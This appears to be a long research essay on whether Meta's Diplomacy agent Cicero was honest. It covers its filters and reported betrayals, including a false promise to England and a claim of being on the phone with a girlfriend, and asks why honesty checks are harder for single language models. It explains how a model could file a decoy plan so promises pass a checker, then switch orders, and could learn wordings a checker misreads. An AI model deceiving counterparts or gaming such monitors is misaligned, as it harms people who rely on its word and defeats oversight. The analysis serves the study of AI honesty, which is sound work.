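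It is less clear whether honesty helped Cicero win. Goff told Vice that Cicero did better when it didn't lie, even when that meant telling players it was going to attack them. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* also quotes Adam Lerer, another member of the team, who gave a narrower reason for abandoning deception, that Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would damage its later cooperation with the other player. That would explain why lying didn't help Cicero, but an agent with better foresight might benefit from it.

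The published experiments don't settle whether honesty helps Cicero score more points. In simulated games against six copies of an agent that imitates human play, Cicero averaged 32.0% of the points and a version with no intents and no filters averaged 35.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. Against six copies of Cicero itself, the version without intents scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share. Removing the honesty constraint therefore made no clear difference. However, Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the imitation agents respond to how many messages they receive and hardly at all to what the messages say, so these games are a poor test of whether honesty helps.

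Cicero's messages may have mattered little to its success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 paper, compared players' messages with their moves and reported experiments in which removing some of Cicero's ability to communicate didn't impair its ability to win. According to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Cicero won 20 of the 24 games in the study, but its messages often didn't reflect what it intended to do. This account of its messages is less favourable than the 92.9% in Meta's ratings. If Cicero won mainly through its tactics, it could be honest and still win, so its league results provide little evidence of how much honesty would disadvantage an agent that depends on persuasion.

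### One requirement out of three

Cicero's design enforces the first of the three requirements, that a message match the plan when the agent sends it, but only imperfectly and only for what Cicero says about the current turn's moves. Within those limits the constraint is real, because the planner gives the dialogue model Cicero's actual plan and never a false one.

The design doesn't enforce the second requirement, that an agent not mislead by selection or silence. No filter checks for this, and the model that decides whether to write to England doesn't take the intent as input. The design also doesn't enforce the third requirement, that an agent keep to its plan or announce the change. Cicero computes a new plan after every message and plays the latest one. It has only a slight preference for moves that fit the conversation to keep it to an earlier promise, and no rule makes it tell England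 when it drops that promise.

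## What Cicero's constraint let through

Cicero's honesty constraint applied to a message only at the moment Cicero sent it. After Meta released transcripts of the games, other researchers checked what happened afterwards and found exchanges that look like ordinary treachery. They disagree with Cicero's developers about whether Cicero was lying in these exchanges.

### Three betrayals and an excuse

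In their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, Peter Park and colleagues examined the transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero played France and first agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised to support England if another country moved in there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that the attack could go ahead and that England thought it had French support.

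In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to take safe gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

In the last example, which doesn't involve moves, Cicero's computers failed for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

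Park and colleagues say they found numerous examples like these and describe a clear pattern of broken commitments. But they don't give a count, and Cicero sent more than 5,000 messages in the league, so their examples show what the constraint could let through but not how often it did.

### Did Cicero lie or change its mind?

Cicero's developers had already offered an explanation. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, team member Mike Lewis says that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that it sometimes changed its mind. Answering questions on Reddit, MetaAI_Official likewise said that Cicero did not intentionally lie, but that it didn't always follow through on what it had discussed because it might change its mind about its moves.

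Park and colleagues reply that this can't explain the North Sea example, because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before it promised England anything. If it had promised to defend England first and decided to attack later, the promise could have been sincere when Cicero made it.

This is a strong argument against a single change of plan, but it doesn't rule out two. Cicero computes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it could have planned the attack while talking to Germany, dropped it while talking to England, and returned to it afterwards. This explanation would be hard to believe from a person, since people rarely reverse their plans twice in a few minutes and tell each listener what they want to hear. It is less far-fetched for Cicero, which doesn't consider its previous plan when it makes a new one.

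Cicero may also have had two plans at once. Bakhtin and colleagues write that in the league games, the computers handling the six conversations operated "wholly independently". The computer writing to England could therefore have used a plan to defend the North Sea while the one writing to Germany used a plan to attack it. Each message would have matched the plan behind it, even though Cicero could not carry out both.

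Alternatively, the promise may have been an error that the filters missed. The intents behind these messages would show which explanation is right, but Park and colleagues argue from the messages and their order. Their claim that Cicero never intended to keep the promise is therefore plausible but unproven. The claim that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance is less consistent with Cicero's design. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and didn't model how its messages would affect its relationships over a whole game.

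Even if Cicero was sincere when it promised to defend the North Sea, that did little to help England, because Cicero was planning an attack again by the time it wrote its last message to Germany. That message shows that the system had the information it needed to warn England. The dialogue model reads Cicero's conversations with all six players, so it could infer from the earlier promise what England believed. But the planner has no variable for what England believes about Cicero's promises, and no rule required Cicero to correct a belief that it had created and then made false.

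The two sides also use different standards. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so a series of sincere promises, each dropped without warning, could count. They also hold that a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then upholds it. This is stricter than the requirement to keep a promise or announce the change, because a player who openly calls off a truce would fail it. Meta's defence covers only whether the message matched the plan.

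| Exchange | Did the message match the plan when sent? | Did Cicero mislead by selection or silence? | Did Cicero keep its word or announce the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to defend England in the North Sea | Disputed | Yes, at the latest when it told Germany they were ready | No |
| Agreement with England on an empty zone | Possibly | Yes, once it planned to attack | No |
| Non-aggression agreement with Russia | Unclear, since it covered later turns | Yes, once it planned to attack | No |
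| The girlfriend | There was no plan to match | The statement itself was false | It made no promise |

The table is based on the assumption that Cicero did not warn England or Russia. Park and colleagues mention no warning, and Russia's question suggests that the attack was a surprise. If there was no warning, all three betrayals fail the second and third requirements, whichever side is right about the first.

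### What the plan left out

Several features of the design made such exchanges likely, most importantly how often Cicero replanned. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, or about 18 for each of the 16 turns in which players could negotiate. Although it sometimes reused a stored plan, it had many chances to change its plan before orders were due.

A small change in Cicero's forecasts could be enough to reverse its plan, because it always commits to a single set of orders. Suppose Cicero expects 20.0% of the final score if it leaves Belgium alone and 19.9% if it attacks, so it tells England that it will stay out. Then a friendly message from Italy makes Cicero's southern border look slightly safer, and the score it expects from attacking rises to 20.3%. Cicero now plans to attack. Its promise was honest when it made it, but was a poor guide to what it would do.

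Cicero's promises about later turns were even less tied to its planning, because an imitation model, not the planner, supplied the orders for those turns. Each turn, the planner started again from the new board and didn't have to follow those orders. The filter that compared messages with the plan checked only Cicero's orders for the current turn, so it could catch a promise of lasting peace with Russia only if the promise conflicted with those orders. Non-aggression agreements and alliances are mostly promises about later turns.

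An intent is a list of orders, so it can't represent the condition in a conditional promise. If Cicero tells Turkey "I'll help you in the autumn if Russia attacks you this spring", the list can contain Cicero's orders for one possible future but not for both. The promise about the North Sea was also conditional, but a single order could have expressed it. All players reveal their orders simultaneously, so France couldn't wait to see whether someone invaded and had to order a unit to support England in advance to keep its promise. A developer could therefore have checked Cicero's intent for that order, but a plan without it would not contradict the promise as plainly as an order to attack.

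The constraint also let through talk about things outside the game, such as Cicero's mention of a girlfriend, because the plan could neither support nor contradict it. The dialogue model had learned from human players and answered as a person might have. Meta's team tried to block such talk with its list of banned words and phrases. The list and similar checks for unsupported claims caught ten of 1,330 sampled drafts from the first 15 league games.

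Cicero's reply about a girlfriend was a lie only if Cicero believed it was false. As Bakhtin and colleagues describe the design, Cicero had no record of why it had been absent or whether it was a person, so it's hard to say that it believed anything on the subject. Park and colleagues call the reply a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have made the player trust Cicero more. If it did, the reply supported the false impression that Cicero was human, which Meta's team had created deliberately. The team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and expected players to treat it differently if they knew it was an AI. In an earlier experiment without messages, some people had tried to identify the AI player to attack it. The team told all participants about the AI after the experiments ended.

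Cicero's explanation to Russia has a similar problem. It sounded like a report of Cicero's reasoning, but the dialogue model's inputs didn't include the planner's reasons for the attack. Bakhtin and colleagues list explanations of Cicero's actions among the things that intents couldn't control. The planner may have predicted a Russian attack, but the dialogue model could have written the same sentence even if the planner hadn't.

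The filter also missed about a third of the contradictions that an annotator had found in a test. In a practice game against one of the paper's authors, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army to Venice. It later said that it didn't like the move, and Italy protested that Cicero had suggested it. Cicero gained nothing obvious from the contradiction and probably just lost track of the conversation. Mistakes like this make it harder to tell from a transcript which of Cicero's false statements served a purpose.

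### What a broken promise cost Cicero

Cicero did have some reason to keep its word. To choose its orders, it used the rule

choose the a that maximizes u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Here a is a complete set of orders, and u(a) is Cicero's expected score from it, given its forecast of the other players' moves. τ(a) is the probability that a person in Cicero's position would give those orders after the same conversations. People who promise to stay out of Belgium usually do, so if Cicero has made that promise, τ is higher for the orders that keep it. The logarithm is natural.

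How much this matters depends on the scale of u. The supplement describes u as a prediction of a player's final score, where the seven players' scores add up to 1. The average score is therefore 1/7, or about 0.143.

Suppose the orders that keep the promise have a probability of 0.5 and the orders that break it have a probability of 0.005. The betrayal is 100 times less likely, so its penalty relative to keeping the promise is 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero will break the promise if the expected gain is more than 1.4% of the total score, which is about a tenth of an average player's share.

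| How much likelier a person would be to keep the promise | Gain needed for Cicero to break it | As a share of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.002 | 1.5% |
| 10 times | 0.007 | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 0.014 | 9.7% |
| 1,000 times | 0.021 | 14.5% |

Successful betrayals can be worth much more than this. In the earlier example of four players finishing with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the second-placed player gained 0.067 by taking one centre from the leader on the last turn. For the rule to prevent that betrayal, people would have to be about five billion times more likely to keep the promise than to break it. A betrayal that unlikely would probably not be among the 35 sets of orders Cicero considered, so the shortlist could rule it out even if the penalty didn't. But people betray each other in Diplomacy, especially when they gain from it, and τ reflects that.

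The penalty works better as a tie-breaker. In the example where Italy's message made an attack on Belgium slightly more attractive, the gain was only 0.003. Cicero would keep its promise to stay out of Belgium if a person would be at least three times as likely to stay out after promising to. Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that λ, though small, led Cicero to prefer orders consistent with its dialogue when several had similar values.

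According to the supplement, the team also raised λ when the outcome of a game was uncertain, lowered it when the outcome was nearly settled, and multiplied it by ten on the first turn. It isn't entirely clear whether these adjustments applied to Cicero's choice of its own orders or only to its forecasts. If they did apply to its own orders, the penalty of 0.014 would rise to about 0.14 on the first turn, when betrayal seldom gains much, and could fall to 0.003 when the outcome was nearly settled.

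In most of its forecasts, Cicero assumed that an opponent would stick more closely than it would itself to what people normally do after such a conversation. The forecasts used six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, and Cicero's own value of 0.003 is about equal to the second lowest. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they did this on purpose, to give Cicero more freedom to depart from typical human play when that play was poor.

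The rest of the rule gave Cicero almost no incentive to protect its reputation. The model that supplied u had learned from games without messages and took the board and recent orders as input. It may have learned that attacking a neighbour tends to lead to further fighting. But for a given forecast of the other players' moves, u was the same for an attack on Belgium whether or not Cicero had promised England peace. A human player would expect a broken promise to make England angrier about the attack and less willing to believe the next promise.

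Meta's team made Cicero's messages closely match its plan, but what it had said only loosely constrained what it planned. Raising λ would not have been a good fix, because τ reflects how people generally tend to play as well as what Cicero has promised. A large λ would have made Cicero keep its promises more often, but also play more like an average person, mistakes included. A separate penalty for contradicting its own messages would have avoided that problem.

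The team could also have let Cicero change its plan but required it to announce the change. The intent-correspondence filter already estimated whether a draft message fitted the current plan. After each new plan, Cicero could have run the same check on the messages it had already sent that turn and written to any player whose information was out of date. The check would have repeated the filter's errors, and Cicero would have lost the advantage of surprise. Bakhtin and colleagues describe no such step, and one part of their design would have worked against it.

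### The filter that kept plans quiet

Cicero wrote its messages from its real plan, so it risked giving that plan away. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player about to play rock shouldn't honestly say so. So they added a value-based filter that removed draft messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects.

Cicero writes eight drafts of a message, to England for example. For each draft, it predicts what England would do after reading it. The imitation model makes a first guess, which the planner adjusts to account for England's own interests. Cicero then calculates the score it can expect from carrying out its planned orders. If the expected scores for the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the three worst drafts and picks one of the other five at random. The team set these thresholds so that the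 filter would remove drafts about 15% of the time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that France is about to attack Belgium and expects a final score of 0.22 if the attack succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. If France announces the attack, England has a 90% chance of defending Belgium, and France's expected score is 0.193. If France instead remarks that Norway is empty, that chance falls to 30% and France's expected score rises to 0.211. The difference between the two expected scores is large enough to trigger the filter. Cicero is likely to include the announcement among the three drafts it discards and to keep the remark about Norway.

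The value-based filter would also score a denial of the attack well. It doesn't check whether a message is true, so Cicero relies on the intent-correspondence filter to remove lies. Together, the two filters tend to remove both messages that contradict a hostile plan and messages that reveal it, leaving mostly small talk, vague remarks and messages about other topics.

There is a good case that this is only discretion, since Diplomacy players don't owe their opponents advance notice of every attack. The filter discarded the three worst drafts and chose among the others at random, rather than searching for the most manipulative message, and most of the time it did nothing. Some of the drafts it removed were bad diplomacy, such as a proposal that would have annoyed an ally. When Diplomacy experts compared kept messages with removed ones, they preferred the kept message in 62% of the pairs where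 they had a preference, but they were judging the messages' quality rather than their honesty.

The filtering could be called misleading by omission because the filter discarded the announcement for its effect on England's moves. If England's fleet had been certain to leave whatever France wrote, all eight drafts would have had about the same value and the announcement could have stayed. Withholding it was therefore intentional by the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, in which an outcome is fixed to see whether behaviour changes. The omission matters most when England is relying on an earlier promise from Cicero. If Cicero promised to stay out of Belgium and then changed its plan, the honest thing would be to tell England, but the filter was built to remove that kind of message.

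Whether the filter aided deception depends on Cicero's earlier messages. If Cicero had made no promise about Belgium, the filter withheld only information that Cicero was entitled to keep secret. If it had made one, the filter helped preserve a false belief that Cicero was responsible for. The design didn't distinguish between these cases, but it could have done so by exempting drafts that corrected an earlier message.

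*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes Cicero's play as an example of an agent learning to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. That description doesn't fit this filter, because Meta's team built it by hand and it works by predicting the recipient's moves.

Silence is informative in Diplomacy too. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a commentary by someone who has played the game online, observes that people talk a lot to players they want as allies and become curt with those they are about to betray. Cicero gave less of this warning, because the model that decided whether it should message a player didn't take its plan as input. It could keep messaging England at the usual rate while preparing to attack. Some of the signal remained because Cicero had a rule to message players it planned to cooperate with, but after the first two game-years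 that rule accounted for less than about 16% of its messages.

### Counting broken promises in 24 games

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues measured Cicero's conduct more systematically in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. They recruited the people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game, and told them they would be playing against a computer. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the moves they planned. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

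To find broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into a structured list of the moves mentioned. A commitment counted as broken if a player agreed to a move but did not include it in their final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
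| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to another human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero. The rates per message support this, but Cicero sent about twice as many messages. The same figures work out to about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero player and 1.4 for each human. Much of Cicero's apparent advantage may come from sending more messages that contained no promises.

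The detector was also unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It couldn't detect a broken alliance unless the players had named particular moves, and it used only the previous message as context. It would probably have missed some of the betrayals that Park and colleagues describe, so the low rates don't contradict their findings.

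The rates also don't show how often Cicero lied, because the researchers compared messages with final orders and so counted a sincere promise that Cicero later dropped in the same way as a lie. They recorded Cicero's intents but used them to measure persuasion. There is no figure for Cicero comparable to the one for the people in the study, who marked 318 of their own messages as lies. They sent 273 of these to Cicero, about 5% of their messages to it, and 45 to each other, about 2% of their messages to each other.

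Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. But their suspicions are poor evidence of lying. They marked 162 messages from other humans as lies, and the senders had marked only five of those as lies.

### How much the talking mattered

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance. Comparing players of the same power is more informative. As each of the seven powers, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than humans did. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres and humans averaged 1.0. As Turkey, the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. As Italy, the difference was only 0.2 centres.

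Cicero was much less successful at persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient hadn't planned the move before the conversation and then made it. Humans and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. Humans persuaded other humans 21.1% of the time, while Cicero persuaded them 10.9% of the time. Since the players could often tell which opponents were Cicero, part of the difference may reflect distrust of a machine.

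The researchers also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four were silent. In a third of the games, the three wrote normally. In another third, only their messages about game moves went through, and in the rest, their messages were replaced with random ones from old games. Players did best when messages were limited to game moves, but they gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 2.8 from playing France instead of Russia.

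These games show that what Cicero says makes little difference to other copies of Cicero, which isn't surprising, since its planner discounts proposals that don't suit the recipient. Other results suggest that talking does help. In Meta's simulations, a version of Cicero that neither sent messages nor took account of them scored 10.5% against six normal copies, below the equal share of 14.3%. In the league games against people, Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with the ones it would have given before any conversation. Moves in which one player successfully coordinated support with another rose from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for human players.

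Cicero's wins are therefore weak evidence that honest talk helps a player win. It won largely through its choice of moves, it persuaded people only half as often as they persuaded each other, and it broke specific commitments about as often per game as they did. The evidence that deception helps is weak for a similar reason. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game in which it betrayed England, finishing with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But they don't show how it would have done if it had kept its word, and an agent with Cicero's tactical strength might have won anyway.

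Meta's comparison with a version of Cicero that had no intents doesn't settle the question either. That version was free to contradict its plans, but it couldn't choose lies that would help it. A proper test would need an agent that could lie well, a copy that had to be honest, and human opponents who responded to what each said.

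## Why the same check is harder in a single language model

Cicero's developers could compare its messages with its plan because different parts of the program did the planning and the writing. The comparison depends on four premises:

1. A plan exists before the agent writes a message.
2. The agent writes the message from that plan.
3. The agent takes its move from the same plan.
4. The possible moves form a finite list, and a program can translate what players say into moves on that list.

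All four premises held for Cicero's orders in the current turn, although its dialogue model and filter made mistakes. In an end-to-end language model, one network writes both the messages and the orders, so any of the first three premises can fail. The fourth holds only in some games.

### Where the premises break down

A language model that plays France can write "I'll stay out of Belgium" before its orders are determined. Shkolnikov's guessing game is a small example of the same problem, because the model reports having chosen a number when no number has been fixed.

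The difference from Cicero is easy to state in symbols. Let x be the board and the conversation so far, m a message, and a the orders that follow. The language model writes m first and a later, so the probability of getting both is

p(m, a | x) = p(m | x) × p(a | x, m).

By the rules of probability, this also equals p(a | x) × p(m | x, a). The first formula corresponds to a player who talks and then decides, and the second to a player who decides and then talks. Since the two are equal, messages and orders alone can't show whether the decision or the message came first.

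Suppose a developer runs the same position 100 times, and France promises peace in 80 runs and attacks in 20 of those. One model might decide to attack before promising peace, and so lie in those 20 runs. Another might promise peace and choose its orders only afterwards. The transcripts would be identical. The second model's promise is defective too, because it conveys an intention that doesn't exist yet, but a filter would have no plan of attack to catch. A developer would need evidence from the model's reasoning or internal activity to tell the two apart.

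A developer can supply the missing plan by making the model write one before it writes a message, but the message then has to follow from the plan. Cicero's dialogue model had learned from millions of messages, each labelled with the moves it conveyed, so its messages usually fitted the plan it was given. A general language model doesn't learn this link from ordinary text. Novels and histories are full of rulers who resolve to attack and then promise peace, so the model may well follow a plan of attack with a denial.

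Some evidence also suggests that a language model's stated plan may have little influence on what follows. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had bargaining agents state what they would concede, and what they wanted in return, before each offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The outcome depended more on the agents' opening offers than on what the two sides valued. The experiment measured bargaining skill, not honesty, so this evidence is only suggestive.

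The third premise can fail because the model writes its move in a separate step. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes language models that exchanged messages while playing a repeated game in which option A meant defecting and option B meant cooperating. In one trial, Claude proposed that both players choose B and then chose A, while its opponent cooperated. In another, Claude said that both players choosing A would be cooperation. The second case looks like confusion about the rules. The first looks like treachery but could also be confusion, and nobody can rule that out without a recorded plan. Other models in the same experiments did what they said they would.

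The fourth premise holds up well in Diplomacy. To test a promise about Belgium, a checker needs only the orders for the few units that could affect Belgium, so it doesn't have to search every possible combination of orders. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to choose orders, reports that a player can control up to 34 units with about 26 possible actions each. That allows some 10^48 combinations, and even five units allow about 12 million. DipLLM's model writes its orders one unit at a time in a standard notation, which software can read as easily as it could read Cicero's intents.

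The possible moves in a sale are much harder to list. The haggling agents in *AgreeMate* (2024) first pick one of eleven dialogue acts, such as "offer", "insist" or "inform", and then write a sentence to match. A program could confirm that "the battery is new" is an "inform", but the label doesn't show whether the statement is true. People selling things mostly lie about the goods or the lowest price they would accept, neither of which is a move in the game.

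### Cicero's networks were opaque too

Developers could read only the orders that Cicero's planner passed to its dialogue model. The dialogue model and the models that valued positions, labelled intents and filtered messages were all neural networks, and nobody could read from them why Cicero preferred an attack or chose a particular phrase. Even the judgement that an English sentence contradicted the orders came from another network. Bakhtin and colleagues call the control that intents gave them "imperfect".

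A single opaque network is harder to check than Cicero, which also had opaque parts, because Cicero's readable plan came from outside the model that wrote its messages. That dialogue model didn't choose the moves, so it wasn't planning attacks that its messages could hide. Meta's team also trained it to imitate what people write and never rewarded it for the points its messages earned. When a message contradicted the plan, the most likely explanation was therefore a mistake. Only the value-based filter selected messages for their effect, and it discarded just the worst drafts.

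In a language model trained to win, the same network produces the messages and the orders, and training reinforces whatever messages lead to a better result, even if they are false. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) saw signs of this five years before Cicero.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained what they describe as the first end-to-end models for negotiating in natural language. Mike Lewis later worked on Cicero. In the 2017 task, two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player knows only what the items are worth to them, and the full set is worth 10 points to each. They chat, and then each reports the agreed division. If they don't agree or their reports conflict, both get nothing.

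Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between people and trained a network to reproduce them word by word, given one player's values. At the end of a conversation, further layers of the same model read the dialogue and produced the division. The model's final move therefore came directly from the conversation, with no plan in between. They chose this design partly because nobody had to annotate the human conversations with what each speaker was trying to do. Cicero's team later needed such annotations and built a separate model to produce them.

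The imitating model was too willing to compromise. Against people, it averaged 4.7 points and they averaged 5.8. The researchers made two changes. First, they let the model practise against a fixed copy of itself and adjusted it according to its score. A word at position t in a conversation of length T received credit in proportion to

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ),

where r is the model's final score, μ its average score so far, and γ = 0.95. If the model scores 10 when its average is 6, the last word gets a credit of 4, and a word 20 places earlier gets about 1.4. The credit depends only on the score, so a false word that helps to win the hats earns as much as a true one.

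The second change made the model look ahead. It drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest average score. Lewis and colleagues note that a model that only imitated people would be unlikely to produce a deceptive message, because the people in their data were generally honest, but that such a message might still score well in this search.

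Together, the two changes left the model's average against people almost unchanged at 4.6 points and mainly lowered its opponents' average, to 4.2. The model bargained harder and scored 8.0 when there was a deal, up from 6.2, but the share of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 57.2%.

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which the models feigned interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as if it were a concession, but they don't give a count. Their printed example has four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats are worth anything to the model. The model opens by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refuses, saying the ball is worth nothing to them. The model then asks for just the hats, and the person agrees. The model gets all 10 of its possible points, and the person gets 6.

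The example supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that their agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The model never said it wanted the books, so it didn't lie. At most, it misled the person with its offer, and people who haggle also open high. The only false statement in the exchange seems to be the person's, because the ball was worth 2 points to them. A filter like Cicero's would also have passed the opening offer, since the model would have scored 10 points if the person had accepted.

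Another habit looks more like a false statement. The model often started a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposed something different. Lewis and colleagues suggest it did this because people in the training data usually wrote such words at the end of a conversation, after which their partners seldom kept bargaining. The words therefore seemed to make acceptance more likely in the simulations. Real people found the habit frustrating.

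More recent work provides better evidence that training for points makes negotiators less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training a language model to increase its own gains, as either buyer or seller, made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. The training penalized the model for moving away from its original behaviour, much as Meta's team had done to keep Cicero's play close to that of humans, but the penalty didn't preserve honesty. Points are still a common training target. *IB-RL* (2026) reuses the books-and-hats game to train language models. The model's instructions state that its reward is "determined solely by the points" it receives.

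### Wrapping the model in modules

A developer might reply that the premises don't need to hold inside the network if the software around it can make them hold. Language models can already write legal orders, follow a format and judge whether two texts conflict. One turn in a wrapped version of France could go as follows:

1. Before the talks, the model writes its orders. The software checks that they are legal and stores them.
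2. The model reads the stored orders and the conversation, and drafts a message.
3. A second model, the checker, compares the draft with the stored orders and blocks it if they conflict.
4. The model can replace the stored orders at any time before the deadline.
5. At the deadline, the software submits the orders that are stored.

Suppose France's stored orders are to attack Belgium from Picardy with support from Burgundy. France drafts a message to England, "I have no designs on Belgium this turn", and the checker blocks it. Its next draft, "Norway's empty, and Russia can't get there before you", passes because it doesn't conflict with any of the stored orders. France could also write nothing to England, and the checker would have nothing to examine. So far the design works about as well as Cicero's, perhaps better if the checker understands English better than Cicero's filter did.

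But France can also start by storing orders for both armies to hold. It writes "I'll stay out of Belgium this turn", which matches the stored orders and passes the check. A minute before the deadline, it replaces those orders with the attack, and the software submits the attack. France has deceived England and taken Belgium, even though every message matched the stored orders when France sent it.

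Cicero could produce the same sequence if its plan changed, but its planner had no reason to store orders other than those it rated best. In the wrapped version, the same network files the plan and writes the messages, and the wrapper can't ensure that the plan is sincere. If the network's instructions describe the checker, or if it was trained with the checker in place, it may come to file plans that let useful promises pass the check.

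A stricter version could add the step Cicero lacked by rechecking France's earlier messages whenever France replaces its orders. If the new orders conflict with the promise to England, the software would send England a retraction before accepting the orders. It would also refuse changes in the last few minutes so England has time to respond. France could still file a false plan, but it would gain little because England would hear about the change.

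| Requirement | What the wrapper secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The message matches the plan when sent | A match with the stored orders, if the checker reads both correctly | Whether France meant those orders |
| The message doesn't mislead by selection or silence | Nothing | The talk of Norway, and saying nothing |
| France keeps its word or announces the change | The submitted orders are the last ones stored, and under the stricter version England gets a warning | Promises about later turns, and promises too vague to translate into orders |

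The legality check in step 1 matters because language models sometimes write invalid orders. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets off-the-shelf language models play the full game, and the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. When a model keeps giving invalid orders, the software makes the unit hold its place. A model could therefore promise support in good faith, write the order incorrectly and leave its ally without help. The check would reveal the mistake before the model made the promise.

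The checker would make mistakes too. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in messages, and tested it by having three copies with different randomness settings label 50 messages. The copies agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.5. These figures imply that the copies would have agreed about 68% of the time if they had guessed at the same overall rates. Copies of one model may also make the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. A checker in the wrapped design would have an easier task because it would see the exact orders, and a newer model would probably do better. But if training rewards a model for messages that pass the check and still win territory, the model may learn wordings that the checker misreads.

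### Agents that already have the parts

Since 2024, researchers have built several agents with some of these modules, but mostly to make them play better or to measure them. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) splits a language-model Diplomacy player into steps for judging relationships, setting sub-goals, negotiating and choosing orders. The agent sets its sub-goals before the conversation, so the first premise holds loosely. But before it writes to another player, it works through a list of questions that includes "Is it necessary to deceive the opponent?" It is designed to seek agreements with potential allies and to try to deceive enemies.

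Richelieu also has most of what an honesty check needs, but applies it to other players. To judge whether England is telling the truth, it compares England's message with the sub-goals it infers for England, looks up similar past situations, and considers a credibility score based on whether England's earlier statements proved true. It could check its own messages more reliably, because it wouldn't have to infer its own sub-goals. Guan and colleagues describe no such check. An agent can therefore be modular without being honest, and a readable plan can help it lie more consistently.

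The software from Duffy and colleagues is close to the wrapped design, but its steps come in a different order. After negotiating, a model writes a private summary with a field called "intent", where it lists the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". It then writes its orders separately. A model can therefore record in plain English that it is about to break a promise, but the published prompts contain no step that compares messages with intents before the messages go out. A developer could add one by asking for the intent before the talks and sending each draft message to a checker.

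In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a negotiating model lists five tactics, states which one it has chosen and bases its message on it. This satisfies the second premise for tactics, but a tactic isn't a move. If the chosen tactic is to bluff about a rival offer, the message that matches it best is a bluff. A measure in *SPIN-Bench* (2025) has the same problem. A second model rates whether a Diplomacy message fits the sender's negotiation strategy, so a lie that fits the strategy would get a good rating. The rating is also used only to evaluate the players and can't stop a message.

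Other researchers have built filters that stop messages for reasons other than dishonesty. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) puts a program between two negotiating agents to reject any message that breaks the rules of the protocol, such as a bid revealed before bidding closes. The program returns the message to the sender with an error and keeps a log. The paper's examples of hard rules concern the form and timing of offers, so a false claim in a valid format would pass. A developer could add an honesty check at the same point, but it would also need access to the sender's plan.

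*TERMS-Bench* (2026) has the interface closest to Cicero's. It tests negotiating agents against a simulated opponent whose action and price come from a separate program. A language model puts these into words, with instructions to repeat the exact price and add no new information. Much like Cicero's dialogue model, the language model doesn't choose the offer it describes. But this arrangement guarantees only that the words state the offer correctly. The program could still ask for $900 when it would accept $600, and the message would accurately state the $900 price.

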